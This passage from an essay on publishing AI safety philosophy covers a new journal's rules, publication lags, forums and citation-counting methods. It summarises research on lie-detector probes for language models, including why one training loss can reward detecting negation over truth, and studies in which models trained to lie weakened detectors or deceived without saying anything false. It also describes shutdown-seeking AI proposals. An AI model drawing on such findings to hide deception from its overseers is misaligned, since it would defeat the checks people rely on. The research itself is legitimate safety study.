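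The September rules are more favorable to philosophers than that reply was. They list moral philosophy, including metaethics, among the topics the editors especially welcome, alongside decision theory and agent foundations. But according to the same rules, the journal is currently unlikely to review papers on "societal impacts, ethics, and governance of AI". The boundary is unclear, since many philosophers use "moral philosophy" and "ethics" for the same subject. The editors probably want work on what values are or how to combine them, not on how a government or company should use AI.

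Every submission should also make a claim that would still matter if one deleted any particular model, dataset or benchmark. A theorem can pass this test, and so can "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". Four articles from the AI safety issue of *Philosophical Studies* show how the rules might work, judging by their subjects and main claims:

- **Gallow on instrumental convergence** fits best. Whether agents with very different goals would seek the same resources is a question for decision theory, and the answer doesn't depend on any current model.
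- **Levinstein on lie detectors** depends on how much of the argument is general. If it shows only that certain detectors fail on certain models, the claim disappears with those models. An argument about what any such detector could establish would survive, and the rules ask interpretability papers for a formal claim of that kind.
- **Gabriel on the fair treatment of competing claims** passes the deletion test easily, but it is on the unclear boundary. An editor could welcome it as moral philosophy about alignment or decline it as ethics.
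- **Harding and Kirk-Giannini on what AI safety is** also passes the deletion test, since a definition of a field doesn't depend on a model. It would probably fail for a different reason. The journal requires papers to advance our understanding of intelligent systems, and this one is about the people who study them.

The rules therefore seem to suit philosophers who write about agents better than those who write about the field or its place in society. An author with a paper on AI governance might try The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations and ratings of research and has been looking for work on that subject. Reinstein, who helped write the Alignment Journal's plans, also works on The Unjournal.

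The journal's standard of correctness may also cause trouble. It requires arguments to be "sound", which in philosophy means that the premises are true and the conclusion follows from them. Philosophers rarely agree that an argument meets this standard, so applying it strictly would mean rejecting most good philosophy. Reviewers will probably have to settle for arguments without a clear mistake, and the review summary could then explain which premises are in dispute.

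The Alignment Journal has eight senior editors, and only one, Seth Lazar, seems to be a philosopher. He co-edited the invitation-only collection on normative theory in *Philosophical Studies*, so he knows how to judge such work. None of the seven advisers seems to publish mainly in philosophy journals, though Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, co-wrote a book on moral AI. If Lazar has a conflict of interest, as is likely to happen fairly often in such a small field, there may be no philosopher among the senior editors who can supervise a philosophy paper. Recruiting philosophers as action editors would help, but the senior editors would still decide appeals and disputed cases.

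### Open for submissions, with nothing published

The journal began by inviting selected authors in September and opened to everyone in October, as planned. MacKinlay and colleagues announced the opening on 22 October, and the journal's home page had an open invitation to submit papers.

On that date the home page listed four papers under review and no published ones. One paper gives conditions under which a panel of AI reviewers, each possibly misaligned, can safely approve another AI system's actions. A second models the conditions under which pursuing an imperfect substitute for human values ends in catastrophe. The third extends a theorem that sufficiently general agents must contain a model of their world. The fourth, a critical survey of ways to control superintelligent AI, is the only one whose abstract doesn't report a formal result. The journal had found three of the nine reviewers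 it wanted for these papers, but it had opened too recently for that number to mean much.

The journal has not published anything yet, so nobody can judge its effect on alignment research or on philosophy. MacKinlay and Riedel admit that it could fail, for example by wasting researchers' time or becoming one more place to chase status. They have promised to publish turnaround times, reviewers' workloads and authors' satisfaction. Those figures would show whether the process is quick and tolerable, but not whether reviewers catch mistakes. Someone could check that after a year or two by comparing the review summaries with the errors readers have since found in the same papers.

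## How long each route takes

Five dates matter for a journal article: when the author first makes a draft public, when they submit it, when the journal accepts it, when the publisher puts it online, and when the printed issue appears. A publication lag is the time between two of these dates, so a figure for it is useful only if the reader knows which two.

Different people care about different pairs of dates. Readers can use an argument as soon as the draft is public, but a hiring committee usually wants to see an acceptance. The time from submission to acceptance is the best measure of how quickly a journal works, but *Philosophical Studies* seems to print only the acceptance and online publication dates on its articles.

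### One paper from draft to print

D'Alessandro (2023), in *Is Deontological AI Safe?*, asked whether an AI system that followed deontological rules would be safe, and argued that it might not be. He posted this draft on 27 May 2023. The finished article is D'Alessandro (2024), *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*. The journal accepted it on 25 May 2024, put it online on 13 June 2024 and printed it in July 2025. If we count print from 1 July, the lags are:

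| From | To | Days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptance | Online | 19 |
| Deadline of the call (1 November 2023) | Acceptance | 206 |
| First public draft | Acceptance | 364 |
| First public draft | Online | 383 |
| Online | Print | 383 |
| First public draft | Print | 766 |

The "lag" for this one paper could therefore be under three weeks or over two years.

D'Alessandro's submission date isn't public. If he submitted between the call's announcement on 20 June 2023 and its deadline, the journal took between 206 and 340 days (roughly seven to eleven months) to accept the paper, including any time he spent revising it. The average wait that authors reported to the APA was shorter, but it covers only the time to a verdict, which may be a request for revisions rather than an acceptance.

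The draft and the article are clearly versions of one paper. D'Alessandro introduced the draft as an excerpt from a longer paper, and it shares its main argument and many sentences with the article, including the claim that deontology is "no royal road to safe AI". Many deontologists think that the reasons not to harm someone are much stronger than the reasons to benefit them. Every life contains some suffering, so on this view it may be wrong to create a person unless the good in their life greatly outweighs the bad. A powerful AI system that accepted this reasoning might conclude that humanity should die out.

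The largest difference is that the article restores the half of the paper that he had left out of the draft and posted separately. This half defines moral alignment and safety, argues that a system can have either without the other, and gives four reasons to put safety first when they conflict. One is that people can usually reverse a safety measure but not extinction.

D'Alessandro also replaced some forum vocabulary, changing "computronium" to "computational matter". The article's introduction drops the draft's suggestion that if deontology can't make AI safe, it is unclear which moral theory could.

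At least one addition to D'Alessandro's paper came from a referee. In the manuscript he posted after acceptance, he thanks an anonymous referee for asking whether ethical AI is worth building if moral alignment doesn't guarantee safety. He answers in a footnote that moral alignment could still help with more limited systems. For example, a chatbot's designers might want a moral theory with clear implications for deceptive speech.

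### Acceptance and publication can be months apart

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) proposed building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Designers who fear that a system will learn to hack could lock its off switch in a safe that it can open only by hacking, and have it do useful work in the meantime. If it learns to hack, it will open the safe and switch itself off instead of using the skill against people.

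Goldstein and Robinson posted their draft on 31 May 2023, and the journal accepted the article on 30 December, almost five months before it accepted D'Alessandro's. Their article went online on 6 June 2024, only a week before his. Their paper took 213 days from draft to acceptance and 372 from draft to online publication, while his took 364 and 383, so how much faster theirs looks depends on the end date used.

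Review also changed details of this paper. In the draft, Goldstein and Robinson wanted the system to be able to shut down "if, and only if," it developed a dangerous capability. In the published article, they require only the "if" and concede that a system able to shut down early would be less useful. They had also suggested in the draft that a system with the goal of making exactly a thousand paperclips might stop once it had made them, because another would spoil the total. The journal's editor pointed out that it might keep using resources to recount them. An anonymous reviewer suggested that a system might think it is identical with all its copies and try to destroy the world to make sure that none of them survives.

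In both papers, the changes the authors credit to editors and referees improved the argument without altering the main claim. Someone who relied on either draft for a year would have missed some qualifications but understood the main claim.

### Dates for six articles

Three more articles in the issue have earlier public versions. *Instrumental Convergence?* (Gallow, 2023) appeared as a draft on 14 June 2023, and *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) appeared as a preprint on 30 June. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) was the tenth paper in an Oxford institute's 2024 working-paper series, but we can't tell from that when Thornley first made a draft public.

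The table adds the opening article by Harding and Kirk-Giannini. Blank cells are dates that remain unconfirmed.

| Article | First public draft | Accepted | Online | Draft to print (days) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D'Alessandro | 27 May 2023 | 25 May 2024 | 13 June 2024 | 766 |
| Goldstein and Robinson | 31 May 2023 | 30 December 2023 | 6 June 2024 | 762 |
| Gallow | 14 June 2023 | | | 748 |
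| Levinstein and Herrmann | 30 June 2023 | | 2024 | 732 |
| Thornley | | | | |
| Harding and Kirk-Giannini | | | | |

For the four papers with a dated draft, the median lag from draft to print is 755 days and the range is 732 to 766. The range is narrow only because all four drafts appeared within five weeks of each other and the journal printed all four articles in one issue. The two known lags from draft to acceptance, 213 and 364 days, are probably a better guide to what to expect, though two papers are a very small sample.

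Levinstein and Herrmann's paper may also have been accepted by about the end of 2023. The serial number in its permanent identifier is only five lower than the one in Goldstein and Robinson's, which would fit if the publisher assigns these numbers roughly in order of acceptance. If so, acceptance came about six months after the preprint.

### Why these lags may mislead

All of these papers were accepted, so the true average for people who set out to publish a paper is probably longer than the table suggests. An author whom the special issue rejected had to start again at another journal, and the dates of the accepted papers don't show how long that took. If the author who waited 18.6 months for a rejection from *Philosophical Studies* then needed another seven months at a second journal, more than two years would pass between first submission and acceptance.

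Unlike ordinary submission, a special issue also has a deadline, which gives authors a reason to finish and guest editors a reason to keep papers moving. This probably shortens the time to acceptance. But the time to print can be longer than for an ordinary submission, because a paper accepted early has to wait for the slowest one in the issue.

The measured lag from draft to acceptance also depends on when a philosopher posts the draft. D'Alessandro, Goldstein and Robinson posted theirs as part of *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*, so the dates reflect the programme's calendar as well as the state of the papers. A philosopher who posts only a polished manuscript will have a shorter lag even if the journal works no faster.

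A public draft removes most of the delay for readers but helps the author's career much less. D'Alessandro was a postdoctoral fellow in Munich when he posted his draft, and his article gives an Oxford affiliation. Robinson's draft lists her as a postdoctoral fellow at the Australian National University, and the article no longer lists her there. People on short contracts may have to apply for their next job before the journal decides, with only a draft to list. An acceptance helps them as soon as it arrives, so the extra year before print probably matters little.

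### Forums and workshops

A member's post on the Alignment Forum is public immediately, but an author who wants criticism has to wait for a comment that engages with the argument. Nobody seems to have published figures on how long that takes, and some posts get no comments.

The fellows' drafts got useful responses. One commenter on D'Alessandro's draft suggested a simpler rule, that AI should respect the boundaries of people and other agents. D'Alessandro replied that philosophers had been discussing similar views since Robert Nozick in the 1970s, and recommended reading that work before starting from scratch. Another commenter offered a paper of his own on a related argument, and D'Alessandro promised to read it and reply within a couple of days, an exchange that would take months through a journal.

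But comments can be easy to ignore. A reader of the shutdown draft advised its authors to explain in the abstract how the off switch works as a tripwire, since this was the central idea. The published abstract keeps the draft's wording about tripwires and doesn't explain them. An author can refuse a referee's suggestion too, but usually has to give the editor a reason.

Workshops have a fixed, fairly short wait. The 2023 NeurIPS workshop on moral philosophy sent decisions 23 days after its final deadline and took place 70 days after it. In 2026, *Philosophy Meets Machine Learning* promised decisions in 20 days, while ICML's main conference took 92.

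These times cover different amounts of checking, so they aren't directly comparable. A workshop reviewer reads a few pages once, while D'Alessandro's referees read a full article, and at least one of them raised a question that he answered in print. An author who only wants to know whether an idea interests people in the field can find out from a workshop in three weeks instead of waiting seven months for a journal.

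### What two years cost the lie-detector tests

Delay does more damage when the subject changes quickly. Language models change quickly, so Levinstein and Herrmann's article about them is a good test case.

*Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a post on LessWrong, examines two methods for measuring what a language model believes. Each uses a probe, a small program that uses the numbers a model computes while processing a sentence to estimate whether the model represents the sentence as true. A reliable probe could serve as a lie detector because it would show when a model asserts something it represents as false. The post gives results for LLaMA 30b, a Meta model with roughly 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

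The first method, by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, trains a probe on sentences that people have already labelled true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann thought that a model that believes a sentence should disbelieve its negation. If it believes that Paris is in France, for example, it should disbelieve that Paris is not in France, so negated sentences are a natural first test for a probe.

The second method, by Collin Burns and colleagues, needs no labels. It gives the probe a sentence and its negation, and the probe assigns them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. Training then tries to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

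L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a sentence and its negation. The second is small when the probe is confident about one of the two. The hope is that truth is what satisfies both conditions.

But other properties satisfy them just as well. Suppose a probe ignores truth and detects the word "not". It assigns 1 to every sentence without a negation and 0 to every sentence with one, so L = [1 − (1 − 0)]² + 0² = 0, a perfect score. Burns and colleagues tried to prevent this by adjusting the data so that the two groups of sentences looked alike on average. In *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) report that, on their data, the more complex type of probe still consistently learned to detect negation after the adjustment. The simpler, linear probes could no longer do this,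 but they learned other patterns with low loss and no correlation with truth.

The formula also rewards overconfidence. If a model is 70 percent confident in a sentence and 30 percent confident in its negation, a probe that outputs those figures has a loss of 0² + 0.3² = 0.09, while one that outputs 100 percent and 0 percent has a loss of zero. Levinstein and Herrmann argue more generally that this loss does not train a probe to match the model's actual degree of confidence. The usual remedy is a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities, but that requires knowing which sentences are true, and the method was meant to work without such labels.

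The experimental failures aged much faster than the problems with the formula, because they concern particular probes, sentences and models. Meta released Llama 2 less than three weeks after the preprint, and had also released Llama 3 and Llama 4 by the time the journal printed the article. A reader in July 2025 could not safely infer from the failures on LLaMA 30b that the same probes would fail on those newer models. The problems with the formula don't depend on any model, since a reader can check them by hand.

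Levinstein and Herrmann acknowledge that if a model represents truth especially clearly, a probe might find that representation even though nothing in the probe's training guarantees it. They call this a "highly empirical question". The conceptual argument therefore shows that a low loss doesn't prove success, but it can't show that the method will fail on every future model.

The article also argues that several well-known arguments that language models can't have beliefs are mistaken. This part doesn't depend on LLaMA 30b either. The preprint reported the experiments before discussing whether models have beliefs. The journal version reverses this order, which suits philosophers and puts the more durable material first.

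Later work supports the title better than it supports the original evidence. In *Did you lie?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving argue that a fair test needs a model that verifiably believes the opposite of what it says. They found that many models trained for such tests did not meet this condition, which makes earlier results, including negative ones, hard to interpret. They trained 13 new models that showed evidence of the hidden belief. According to a LessWrong summary of the paper, detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie. When the researchers had trained the model to lie, every detector based on its internal activity or output probabilities did much worse. They concluded that existing detectors can't support confident claims about when a model is lying.

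Research on the question has also moved to larger models. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective* describes a lie-detection competition with 19 teams on models of 27 to 120 billion parameters. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can reliably deceive people without saying anything false. A detector that looks only for false statements would miss such deception, and using a larger model wouldn't remove this conceptual problem.

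The two-year delay before print did limited harm because the preprint was available throughout and Levinstein and Herrmann released their code, so other researchers could repeat the tests on a newer model. The delay mainly harmed readers who wait for the refereed version and might assume its experiments are current. Researchers writing similar papers can reduce this risk by naming the tested models in the abstract and stating which claims would still hold for a different model, much as the Alignment Journal now requires.

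### The order in which to combine venues

Archival publication should usually come last because it closes off other venues. An author who doesn't mind being identifiable to referees can post a draft on the forum, take a short version to a non-archival workshop, revise the paper in response to comments from both, and then submit the full version to a journal. If the author prefers a machine-learning conference, the workshop has to come first or at the same time, at least at NeurIPS. A journal article can sometimes go to a workshop afterwards; *Philosophy Meets Machine Learning* allowed this.

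A workshop may take place too late to help with a journal submission. An author who sent a paper to the 2023 workshop on moral philosophy would have received a decision on 29 October, three days before the deadline for the journal's AI safety issue. The poster session came six weeks after that deadline. The author could still have used what they learned there if the journal asked for revisions, but waiting for the workshop before submitting would have meant missing the deadline.

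The order is different for a graduate student who wants referees to judge her paper without knowing her name. She should circulate the draft privately, submit it to the journal, and post it publicly only after acceptance. Most readers will then see the paper at least half a year later, so this makes sense only if she has reason to think her name would count against her. She can still submit to a workshop first if its review is double-anonymous, but she should ask whether the organisers will put accepted papers online with the authors' names.

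The usual mistake is to post a draft and rely on a new title to hide it. Gallow's draft *Instrumental Convergence?* was published as *Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow), but the two abstracts open with the same sentences. A referee who searched for one of those sentences could have found the draft and Gallow's name. An author who has already posted a draft should rewrite the abstract and introduction and tell the editor about the draft, so that the editor can look for referees who haven't seen it.

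The other mistake is to present the paper at a workshop without noticing that the workshop publishes proceedings. A philosopher may go to get comments and later learn that the journal considers the paper already published. Before submitting, the author should look for the word "proceedings" in the call and ask the organisers whether authors can present without having their papers included. If they can't, the author should ask the journal's editor in writing whether a longer version would still be eligible, or submit to the workshop only a part of the argument that the journal article can do without.

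## Measuring who cites whom

A paper can appear on the Alignment Forum, at a workshop and in a journal and still find readers in only one community. Citations are the easiest sign of readership to count. Citation flow is the number or share of references in one kind of venue that point to work in another. The result depends heavily on how one sorts the references.

### How to count

The counter should choose the citing papers by a rule fixed in advance, such as every article in one special issue or every alignment paper at one conference in one year. Picking papers already known to cite across fields would decide the result before the count began. The next step is to sort every entry in each reference list by where the cited work appeared:

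- a philosophy journal, book or encyclopedia
- a machine-learning conference, journal or textbook, or a closely related computer science venue
- a preprint server
- a forum (the Alignment Forum, LessWrong or the EA Forum)
- anywhere else, such as an economics journal, a newspaper or an institute's report
- no venue stated

Each reference counts once, however often the paper mentions it. The totals go into a table with citing venues down the side and cited venues across the top. The share in each cell is

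s(A, B) = c(A, B) / c(A)

where c(A, B) is the number of references from papers in venue type A to works in venue type B, and c(A) is the number of all references from papers in A.

These shares are misleading when one field is much bigger than the other. Suppose philosophers have written 100 papers on AI safety and machine-learning researchers 10,000, each with 40 references, and that 400 references cross in each direction. Philosophers then make 10 percent of their 4,000 references to machine-learning papers, while machine-learning researchers make 0.1 percent of their 400,000 references to philosophy papers. This makes philosophers look a hundred times more open to the other field, but they also have a hundred times as many papers there to cite.

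To allow for this, divide each share by the cited field's share of all the works available to cite:

r(A, B) = s(A, B) / [n(B) / n]

Here n(B) is the number of works in B and n is the number in all venues together. A ratio of 1 means authors cite B about as often as they would if they picked works at random. In the example, the ratio is 0.10 / (10,000 / 10,100) ≈ 0.10 for philosophers citing machine learning and 0.001 / (100 / 10,100) ≈ 0.10 for machine-learning researchers citing philosophy, so the two fields are equally closed to each other.

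With real papers, n is the hardest quantity to set. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that research on bias, misinformation and privacy belongs to AI safety, though many people in the field treat it as marginal. Including this research would change n a great deal. Philosophers also cite old books that no list of AI safety research would contain. It is therefore best to report the plain shares first, then the ratios under two or three values of n.

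### Counts for three articles

Three articles from the AI safety issue of *Philosophical Studies* serve as an example. Levinstein and Herrmann write about lie detectors, Bales asks whether advanced AI would act as if it were maximising expected utility, and Gallow discusses instrumental convergence. Because all three come from one journal, the table has a column for each article and a row for each cited venue.

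| Cited work | Levinstein and Herrmann | Bales | Gallow | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Philosophy | 15 (33%) | 16 (31%) | 13 (52%) | 44 (36%) |
| Machine learning | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) | 3 (12%) | 10 (8%) |
| Preprint server | 7 (16%) | 2 (4%) | 2 (8%) | 11 (9%) |
| Forum | 0 | 8 (16%) | 0 | 8 (7%) |
| Other | 8 (18%) | 24 (47%) | 7 (28%) | 39 (32%) |
| No venue stated | 9 (20%) | 0 | 0 | 9 (7%) |
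| All references | 45 | 51 | 25 | 121 |

The figures for Levinstein and Herrmann come from the 2023 preprint, and the journal version may differ slightly. The sample is only three articles, all on subjects that machine-learning researchers or forum users had already discussed, so the rest of the issue could look quite different.

Levinstein and Herrmann cite machine learning and AI more than philosophy, although the table suggests that philosophers writing about AI safety mostly cite philosophy and rarely cite machine learning. Sorted by subject instead of venue, 19 of their 45 references (42 percent) are to machine learning or AI and 15 are to philosophy. Seven of their nine references without a venue are to machine-learning papers or models, including the method by Burns and colleagues that they spend much of the paper testing. Six of their seven preprints are also by AI researchers.

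Citation counts also depend on which years they cover. Levinstein and Herrmann's philosophy references run from 1958 to 2018, with a median of 1995, while the preprints they cite all date from 2016 or later. A count limited to works from 2018 onwards would include six of the seven preprints but only one of the 15 philosophy references, so a database that covers only recent years would greatly understate how much these two philosophers cite philosophy.

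Bales's refereed philosophy article cites the forums eight times and machine-learning venues once. Five of the eight forum items are Alignment Forum posts, one is from the EA Forum and two are from LessWrong, including a comment on someone else's post. Bales's "other" class also contains eight reports, blog posts and web pages about AI, such as a draft report on when transformative AI will arrive. Together with the forum items, these make up 16 references, as many as he makes to philosophy. Another six references in that class are to formal utility theory, which could be counted as philosophy under a broader definition.

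Gallow doesn't cite the forums, although he posted his draft on one. He does cite four works that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote or co-wrote (a book chapter, a magazine article, a preprint and a workshop paper), and Yudkowsky also wrote a lot on LessWrong. A philosopher can therefore engage with the forums' ideas without adding to their citation count.

Some classifications in the table are debatable. For example, *Minds and Machines* and *Ethics and Information Technology* are counted as philosophy journals, though both also publish work from other fields. Moving them to "other" would lower Bales's philosophy share from 31 to 27 percent. Two careful people classifying the same references could easily differ by a few points on any of these figures, so a published count should include the full list of classified references.

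### Articles that are hard to sort

Another article in the issue, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), criticises the assumption that human preferences adequately represent human values. It appeared in a philosophy journal, but MIT's library lists it under the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science. Its references to machine learning count as philosophy citing machine learning if the row depends on venue, but they may just be computer scientists citing computer science if it depends on the authors' field.

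Counting by venue can also overlook work by philosophers. Berger, who works at a philosophy institute in Bochum, posted his experiments on deception in language models as a preprint, which a count by venue would group with thousands of machine-learning preprints. Recording both the venue and the authors' usual field, with a separate table for each, solves this problem.

Millière's *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) cites a 1965 paper by Bernard Williams and W. F. Atkinson on ethical consistency, a NeurIPS paper on how safety training fails, and an arXiv survey of language-model agents. A machine-learning paper may appear first on arXiv and later at a conference, and authors often keep citing the arXiv version. When this happens, counting the reference as a preprint understates how much a paper like Millière's draws on refereed machine-learning work. Looking up every preprint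 fixes this, but it is slow.

The PhilArchive manuscript of Sharadin's article on instrumental convergence still has several gaps marked "removed for blind review", at least some of which replace references to his own work. A count of self-citations from that version would therefore be too low. It is better to take reference lists from the published article where possible, and to say which version supplied each one.

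### References from machine learning to philosophy

Fewer citations probably run in the opposite direction, from alignment papers to philosophy. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define "values" and rely on preferences instead. It also criticizes alignment researchers for seldom consulting the other disciplines that study human values. This is consistent with a low citation rate, but the review examined how papers treat values, not where their references come from, so a paper that never defines "values" could still cite several philosophers.

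*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) studies the divide between those two fields, and its reference list gives a rough idea of how often such work cites philosophy and the Alignment Forum. Roytburg and Miller work in machine learning and computer science departments and want technical and ethical research to come together, so they had more reason than most to cite philosophers. Of their 58 references, one is to a philosophy book (Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*) and one is to an Alignment Forum post.

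A looser definition of philosophy could also include four articles that Roytburg and Miller cite from the interdisciplinary journals *AI & Society* and *AI and Ethics*, and a preprint subtitled "A Philosophical Analysis". Counting all of these raises the philosophy share to six in 58, or 10 percent. The choice of definition therefore changes the share by a factor of about six, which is probably more than most real differences between papers.

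A single reference list can't establish a rate for the field, and even a sample of twenty papers may be unreliable. If each paper had 50 references and the true share were 2 percent, the sample would contain about 20 references to philosophy, and one author with a philosophy degree could supply half of them. A useful study would need perhaps a hundred papers, and should report both the overall share of references to philosophy and the number of papers that cite any.

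Machine-learning papers sometimes cite both philosophy journals and the Alignment Forum. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a paper on detecting deception, cites Levinstein and Herrmann as well as an Alignment Forum post, *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector?*. That post numbers its references like a journal article, so anyone counting citations can sort them in the same way. Many other posts have only links in the text, and the person counting has to decide whether a link to a definition or an old comment is a citation.

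### Who writes papers together

Roytburg and Miller's main result is about co-authorship. They collected 102,329 papers from the 2020–2025 proceedings of twelve machine-learning and language-processing conferences. They searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model discard papers that were not mainly about either subject. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

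Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing its number of safety keywords by its total number of safety and ethics keywords. A score of 1 meant a pure safety paper, 0 a pure ethics paper, and anything in between a mixed one. They scored authors the same way, based on all their papers. They then linked people who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection.

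They report that 83.1 percent of the links were between people on the same side. The figure was 73.5 percent for safety researchers alone and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers. If there are 100 links between safety researchers, these percentages imply about 36 links between the two sides and 77 between ethics researchers, so 177 of 213 links, or 83.1 percent, are within a side. If each person had formed the same number of links without regard to side, about 51 percent would have been within a side. The separation is real, but its size should be judged against that 51 percent.

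Those three kinds of link account for the 83.1 percent exactly, with no separate category for links to authors with mixed records. But 2,328 of the 4,564 authors in the network, or 51 percent, had mixed records. Roytburg and Miller presumably either left them out of the calculation or assigned each to the nearer side. Leaving them out would remove the researchers most likely to connect the two groups and make the divide look wider than it is.

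Roytburg and Miller also highlight that 5 percent of papers carry more than 85 percent of the bridging links, but the supporting table seems to rank authors, not papers. To find these links, they traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. The 5 percent of authors with the most co-authors were on 88.1 percent of these chains.

Most of this concentration comes from some researchers having a great many co-authors, as they would in almost any field. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the same share of authors was still on 86.4 percent of the chains. Only 1.7 percentage points have anything to do with safety and ethics, so the figures don't support the idea that a few people hold the two fields together.

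Roytburg and Miller also call the connection fragile. When they removed the 200 best-connected authors, the share of chains through the top 5 percent fell from 88.1 to 50.8 percent. But losing its best-connected members would damage any network like this one, and the share fell about as much with shuffled labels, from 86.4 to 47.5 percent.

Their evidence on distance is better but also mixed. Within five steps, 16.9 percent of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with 21.5 percent under random labels. But pairs of ethics researchers were connected slightly less often still, at 15 percent, so part of the apparent divide may just be that ethics research is scattered.

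For our question, the study has three larger limits:

- **It measures co-authorship, not citation.** Roytburg and Miller chose this deliberately, because they consider citations a noisy sign of influence. But two groups can read each other closely without ever writing a paper together, and philosophers often write alone.
- **It compares safety with ethics, not with philosophy.** The instructions to the language model put value alignment under safety and the moral status of AI under ethics, and philosophers write about both.
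- **It covers only conference proceedings.** Journals, preprints, forums and non-archival workshops are missing, so it leaves out the AI safety issue of *Philosophical Studies* and the 2023 NeurIPS workshop on moral philosophy, where philosophers and machine-learning researchers were most likely to meet.

The 83.1 percent figure is therefore good evidence that conference authors in safety tend to work separately from those in ethics, but it is almost no evidence about whether machine-learning researchers read philosophy.

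### Earlier counts

Earlier quantitative studies mostly counted publications. For *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for work from 1985 to 2019 on eleven topics, from AI ethics to reward hacking. They adjusted their searches until about 90 percent of the results in Scopus were relevant. Conference papers made up 48 percent of what they found and journal articles 40 percent.

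Their ranking of journals is an early sign of the split between venues. *Expert Systems with Applications* ranked first for technical work, with 249 articles, while *AI & Society* and *Ethics and Information Technology* tied for first in AI ethics, with 32 each. None of the leading ethics journals was a general philosophy journal such as *Philosophical Studies*. The technical search was so broad that "fuzzy systems" and "decision trees" were among the most common keywords, and few people on the Alignment Forum would consider those topics their field.

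Juric and his co-authors noted that their databases missed a considerable amount of interesting work because it appeared only as preprints or in blogs and their comments. They wrote that publishing this way made researchers more likely to reinvent each other's ideas, but they didn't measure how much of this work there was.

Other researchers have since tried to include informal work. In 2020, Jess Riedel, now a managing editor of the Alignment Journal, and Angelica Deibel released a bibliographic database of AI safety research. In 2022, Jan Kirchner and colleagues compared posts on the forums with papers on arXiv. Anyone counting citations can use projects like these to get a starting list of papers and a better estimate of n for each venue, but they still have to go through the reference lists.

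### Where citation data go wrong

Almost any citation count has four faults, most of which make it overstate or understate the exchange between philosophy and the forums.

**Indexes miss forum posts.** A database built from journals and proceedings may not list a LessWrong post as a work, in which case it can't record what the post cites or who cites it. For example, one of the editors of the AI safety issue posted *Will AI avoid exploitation?* on LessWrong to share Bales's article, the first from the issue, telling readers that it dealt with questions they had often discussed there. The article cites the forums and the post links to the article, but a conventional index would probably record neither. The only reliable way to find such citations is to go through the posts by hand or with software written for the purpose.

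Indexes count versions separately. Levinstein and Herrmann's work exists as a LessWrong post, a preprint and a journal article. In the post, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, they describe themselves as philosophers, "not ML people", and say the paper is for both audiences. Machine-learning researchers may well cite the preprint and philosophers the article, so a count based only on the journal version could miss the machine-learning audience. Gallow changed his paper's title between versions, which makes them even harder for software to match.

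Philosophy's own indexes have related gaps. For one paper, PhilArchive lists nine citing works. Six are articles from the AI safety issue, two are in *Philosophy & Technology* and one is in *AI and Ethics*. None is from a machine-learning venue, but that may only be because the site mostly covers philosophy. The list also describes Atoosa Kasirzadeh's article as a manuscript, although it is in the printed issue. The absence of machine-learning papers from such a list is therefore very weak evidence that machine-learning researchers ignored the cited paper.

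**Authors cite themselves.** This matters little for the three articles in the table, which contain two self-citations in 121 references, but it matters more for a specialised argument. Sharadin relies heavily on his own earlier papers, some of them co-written, about what it means to promote a goal. These references are legitimate, since he is applying his own theory, but they don't show that anyone else uses his theory. Anyone counting citations should report totals with and without self-citations. For a small circle like the CAIS fellows, they should probably also report how often the members cite each other.

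Many citations only acknowledge a topic. Bales lists five forum posts in a single parenthesis to show that people have continued to discuss an argument. He gives one of them, by Elliott Thornley, more attention elsewhere. Thornley had denied that exploitation gives an agent a reason to have complete preferences, which rank any two options or treat them as equal. Bales suspects that the argument from exploitation does work for his own purposes, and explains how those differ from Thornley's. In a citation count, each of the five posts is still one reference.

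In a footnote, Sharadin lists three works that make similar points to his own and thanks an anonymous referee for directing him to the unpublished work on the topic. Those references show what the referee had read at least as much as what influenced Sharadin.

Counting references can also distort the balance between fields within one paper. Levinstein and Herrmann cite five works to support one point, that learning from the environment isn't always worthwhile, and four of the five are in philosophy venues. A reference count gives those four works together four times the weight of Burns and colleagues' machine-learning paper, which matters far more to the argument.

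The best way to tell whether a paper uses work from another field or only mentions it is to have two people read each citation in context. A workable test is to imagine deleting the citation and everything the paper says about the cited work. If the paper would lose a premise, a method or a position it argues against, it uses the work. The two readers should classify the citations separately and report how often they agreed, because the distinction is not always clear.

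Citation counts miss some exchanges between fields. In the preprint of their article, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann criticise the computer scientist Murray Shanahan's argument that language models don't have beliefs. They thank Shanahan for comments in the article's record but not in the preprint's acknowledgements, so he probably responded in between. A citation count would include their citation of him but not his comments on their work, which are stronger evidence of contact between the fields. Anyone studying a small set of papers should therefore read the acknowledgements too, which takes a minute per paper.

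## Which works both communities cite

A work counts as one that both communities rely on if several philosophers and several machine-learning researchers, none of whom wrote it, use or dispute its claims rather than just list it as related reading. This test is stricter than a citation count, which can show that references cross between philosophy and machine learning but not that both communities rely on the same work.

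### What counts as a pass

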